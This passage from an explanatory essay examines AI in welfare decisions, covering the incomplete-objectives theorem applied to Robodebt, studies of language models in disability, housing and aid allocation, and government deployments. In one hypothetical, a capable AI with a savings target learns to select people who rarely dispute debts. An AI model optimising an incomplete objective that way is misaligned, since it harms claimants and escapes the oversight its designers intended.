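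The loss in this example is limited because the agency can't spend fewer than zero hours on hardship. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where the loss can be much greater. It requires that, for any level of value the person chooses, the achievable states at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing any feature far enough leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. This can happen when more of a feature brings diminishing benefits or requires giving up more and more of the others. The theorem also requires that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising the incomplete objective eventually takes the true value below the chosen level, however low that level is.

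An omission doesn't always do harm. If the true value were 3x + y, the agency should still spend all 100 hours recovering money, so leaving y out of the reward would make no difference.

Robodebt fits the theorem fairly well. The government counted savings, and the department removed most of the staff checks that protected people from false debts. The harm could also go further than it could with the hours in the example, because an agency that has stopped looking for hardship can still take people's tax refunds and cut their current benefits.

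MiDAS and the Arkansas formula fit the theorem less well, because neither searched for better ways to reach a goal. They applied fixed rules, which people changed slowly under pressure from budgets, lawyers and courts. A more capable AI with a savings target would be closer to the machine in the theorem. For example, it might learn that people who don't answer letters rarely dispute their debts, and select more of them, even if nobody intended it to.

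The theorem also assumes fixed resources, but a more capable AI could add to them. Suppose AI raises the agency's capacity from 100 staff hours to the equivalent of 200. If the system spends them all on recovering money, the true value is √200, or about 14.1, the same as the best division of the original 100 hours. So the agency could improve on its starting point even with a bad objective, provided the extra recovery work did no harm of its own. But an even split of the 200 hours would give a value of 20.

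One of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to stop the machine from changing the omitted features. If the agency protects the original 80 hours for finding hardship and lets the system use the other 120 to recover money, the value is 19.9, almost the maximum. Protecting an omitted feature is easy when it is a number of hours, but much harder when nobody has listed what the system might damage.

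The other remedy is to let people revise the objective regularly. In the model, this guarantees an improvement only if people choose well which features the objective counts, the machine doesn't waste resources, and the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Robodebt raised debts far faster than the department acted on rulings against the scheme.

Revision can also happen one case at a time. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares AI objectives to contracts, which usually can't cover every situation. People who write contracts sometimes leave a gap for a third party with better information to fill later. A hardship clause does something similar for a benefits law, as long as the case reaches someone who can apply the clause.

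### Tests on disability support

Researchers have begun to test how language models fill such gaps. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) used a question from Poland's disability boards. Board members must decide whether a person needs constant or long-term help because they cannot meet their "basic life needs" alone. A yes can give the family resources that let a parent leave paid work to become a carer.

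The researchers gave fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The average number of yes answers per ten cases was 3.6 for the models, 3.7 for physicians and 5.4 for psychologists.

The two professions rated people's functioning similarly but understood "basic life needs" differently. Most physicians meant physical needs and self-care, such as eating, dressing and walking. Most psychologists also included emotional needs, relationships and communication. The models mostly used the physicians' narrower meaning. If an agency used one of these models without defining the phrase, it would also adopt that meaning, and an autistic person who can dress and eat but can't communicate with strangers might lose support.

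The models were not very coherent either, as their ratings of how well people functioned were not significantly related to their decisions about support. The same was true of the human experts. Neither group reacted significantly to changes in the order of the information or to a photograph of the person looking distressed. However, the samples were small, and the researchers did not give the models a broader definition to apply. A clear instruction might change the models' answers, but someone would have to decide what it should say.

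### Ranking people for scarce housing

Homelessness services often have to rank people because they have too few places. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on this task, using assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people in St. Louis. A model compared two households at a time and chose the more vulnerable. The researchers ran about 40% of all possible comparisons, turned the choices into a full ranking, and then repeated the process.

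Two rankings by the same model had rank correlations of only 0.03 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. A household near the top in one run could therefore be far down the list in another, even though nothing about it had changed. Missing answers also influenced the models' choices, sometimes in opposite directions in different runs.

The models' rankings correlated weakly, if at all, with the city's standard vulnerability questionnaire (−0.20 to 0.22). The researchers then checked how well each ranking predicted which households had received intensive housing help, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For single adults, the questionnaire scored 0.69, one model about 0.62 and the other about 0.52. For families and young people, every method scored between 0.51 and 0.57. This is a weak test of agreement with caseworkers,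 because who got help also depended on which homes were available.

Both models had only seven or eight billion parameters and were much weaker than today's leading systems. The researchers chose models they could run locally to avoid sending confidential records to an outside company. An agency with the same concern might also have to use a weaker model.

A separate test used ten pairs of households from published data, so the researchers could use larger models, including GPT-4. The models chose which household in each pair should get longer-term housing instead of a shelter bed. When they were given only predictions of who would become homeless again, all but one tended to favour the lower-risk household, as had many of the lay people in an earlier experiment. US policy requires homelessness services to consider vulnerability, but the prompt did not tell the models to put the most vulnerable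 first, and they filled this gap in their instructions with a contestable priority.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, then separated two kinds of inconsistency. A model can contradict itself within one run by placing household A above B, B above C and C above A. It can also produce different rankings when the process is repeated. The researchers measured contradictions within a run as follows:

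consistency = 1 − (number of loops ÷ largest possible number of loops)

Thirty households can form at most 1,120 loops, so a model that produced 280 would score 0.75. When there are many loops, a household's rank depends partly on how the software resolves them.

Among the small models tested on three homelessness datasets and one from hospital emergency departments, a Llama model had the fewest loops, while a Qwen model gave the most similar rankings from run to run. An agency that ran only one of these checks would choose a different model depending on which it ran. If a model produces few loops but its rankings vary, the agency may only need more comparisons. Neither check would detect a consistently biased model.

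### How the story is told

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. In one task, a model divided $10,000 among several people. The requests gave different reasons for needing money. For example, one tenant had been laid off, another had quit to look for better work, and a third had been fired for missing shifts because of drinking.

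On average, people whose need had an outside cause received $469 more than people whose need came from their own choice, who in turn received $691 more than people whose need had a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism. People with a stigmatised cause received $795 more if they said they were taking corrective action, such as starting treatment. Someone who had started treatment but did not think to mention it would not get the extra money.

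These differences seem to conflict with Chun and Elkins's finding that hardship stories barely matter. But Chun and Elkins gave the models an explicit rule, while Lukk asked them to set priorities. A model with more discretion can respond to a person's circumstances, but also to whether they seem to deserve help. Lukk points out that people make similar judgements, but that this doesn't make such judgements a good standard for AI.

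In the same study, most models divided the money equally when requests differed only in the claimant's name, and the average gap between white and other claimants was $36. The gap rose to $121 when the requests also told different stories. An agency that tested a model only on applications that were identical except for the name could therefore underestimate its racial bias on real applications. The requests resembled crowdfunding appeals, so the amounts do not predict what would happen in a benefits office.

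### What governments use now

Several governments already use more capable software around benefits and care, though not all of it is based on language models:

| System | Task | Language model? | Role of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada appeals tool | Draft decisions on unemployment appeals | Yes | Verify the draft |
| WISeR, US Medicare | Help decide whether to approve treatment in advance | Not disclosed | Clinicians finalise denials |
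| UK letter scanner | Find signs of vulnerability in post | Yes, a small one used to sort text | Review flagged letters |
| UK message scanner | Find signs of risk in online messages | No, weighted word patterns | Read every message |

Nevada's tool is the closest to a language model that decides benefits. It drafts a ruling from the transcript of an appeal hearing. The tool's Google model also retrieves text from a database of state unemployment law and earlier appeals, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. The state employment department (DETR) wanted to decide appeals faster with limited staff, according to its award submission, *Transforming Public Service* (2025).

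Few results have been published on Nevada's AI tool for unemployment appeals. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) gives a forecast that the tool would cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that disappointing accuracy delayed the rollout.

The time saved also depends on how carefully officials check the drafts. At 150 spoken words a minute, a half-hour hearing produces about 4,500 words, which take 18 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. An official who spends five minutes on the case can't have read the whole transcript. Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* includes a warning that the state would save this much time only if the review were "very cursory". Careful checking matters more in an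 appeal than in a first decision, because the appeal is supposed to catch earlier mistakes.

WISeR is a trial in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Private companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments before Medicare agrees to pay. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the trial began on 1 January 2026 and covers services provided from 15 January. It runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*.

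Each company uses its own proprietary algorithm. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that Medicare's administrators and one of the companies, Humata, would not disclose how Humata's algorithm works or what financial incentives the company had negotiated. But when the administrators launched WISeR, they announced that the companies would receive a share of the savings from averted care. The companies therefore have a financial reason to deny requests, and a payment based on savings alone would be the kind of incomplete objective the theorem describes. Without the terms, outsiders can't tell whether anything offsets that incentive. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that Medicare once paid auditors contingency fees, and that the resulting denials created a large backlog of appeals.

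Early figures from Texas show why physician review matters. About 62% of requests were approved initially, and 84% were approved once physicians had reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved at first, or about 58%. This doesn't prove that the software was wrong about those requests, since it may have passed uncertain or incomplete ones to a physician. But patients may wait longer during the review. BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization* summarises hospital data presented to Congress that showed longer waits for care.

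An appeal may come too late to help. DLA Piper explains that after an unfavourable decision on a request, the provider can appeal only after performing the treatment and submitting a claim. If the provider won't take that financial risk, the patient doesn't get the treatment and the provider can't appeal.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses an AI letter scanner to check about 25,000 documents a day for signs of problems such as suicidal thoughts, domestic abuse and financial hardship. The scanner does not affect anyone's entitlement. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes the scanner's model, BART, which has about 406 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. BART tests whether a letter supports a statement such as "this person is in financial hardship", and staff receive a daily list of the letters it flags.

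A tool like this could have helped the man in the Robodebt case whose suicidal thoughts the department knew about but never marked on his file, though only if staff had acted on the flag. The public evidence on the scanner's accuracy is weak. Before deployment, DWP tested it on at least 15 invented documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed. Staff then checked its results daily, but DWP's public record gives no error rates.

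DWP does give figures for a simpler tool that scans two million online messages a month from people on Universal Credit, the main UK working-age benefit. It searches for words and phrases and adds up their weights. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reports that the tool finds 79.7% of urgent messages and that 15.3% of its flags are correct. At those rates, for every 1,000 urgent messages, the tool would miss 203 and flag about 4,400 that were not urgent.

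Those false alarms take up staff time, but they don't cut anyone's benefit, and a case manager reads every message anyway. The tool can miss unusual spellings and has no access to the person's earlier messages. A language model could probably do better on both, so this is a relatively safe place to use one.

The Independent reports that DWP shelved at least half a dozen AI prototypes, including one that would have summarised evidence for decision letters about disability payments.

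### Fluent reasons and the right to appeal

The letter announcing a decision may be all that a claimant sees of it. In California's food aid programme, this letter is often the only publicly visible reason for the decision, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025). Language models could write much better letters than the notices in Idaho and Michigan, which left out important reasons. A model could give each person a clear explanation naming the facts it had used, so Irene could immediately see that the agency had counted her wages twice.

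A model can explain a wrong decision as clearly as a right one. Lawyers could challenge Michigan's poor forms and Idaho's unexplained cuts. A fluent letter based on a false fact might satisfy the same legal requirement and persuade a claimant not to appeal.

The reasons in a decision letter may not be the ones that produced the decision. In the Polish study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication in its definition of basic life needs but did not grant support more often as a result. A single letter also hides inconsistency between runs. If a model would refuse Irene in six runs out of ten and accept her in four, she could receive a confident refusal and never learn how close the decision was.

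Whether claimants end up better off depends on how many mistakes the model prevents and how many people it discourages from appealing. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 20% of them appeal, and every appeal succeeds. That leaves 800 mistakes uncorrected. Now suppose a language model writes the decisions and only 10% of those wrongly refused appeal:

| | Wrong refusals | Successful appeals | Left uncorrected |
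|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Much better model | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| Slightly better model | 900 | 90 | 810 |

Fewer people suffer an uncorrected mistake with the much better model, even though appeals fall by 70%, but more people do with the slightly better one. In both cases, tribunals and legal aid lawyers see fewer wrong decisions, so they are less likely to notice a fault that affects many people. The appeal rates are invented, and clearer letters could instead lead more people to appeal by showing them what to dispute.

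An agency could reduce the risk by giving claimants the evidence as well as the explanation. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes using a language model only to extract facts from documents. A separate model, built around the statute's conditions, would then decide whether the claimant qualifies. The claimant could see which conditions the system had assessed, what evidence it had used and how certain the result was. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* proposes a related system that checks the reasons in a notice against the law.

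Neither approach would have spared Noor the debt. The system could have shown that she lacked proof of €400, cited the rule as officials then understood it and correctly calculated a debt of €9,000. She would have received a clear explanation containing no error she could appeal against.
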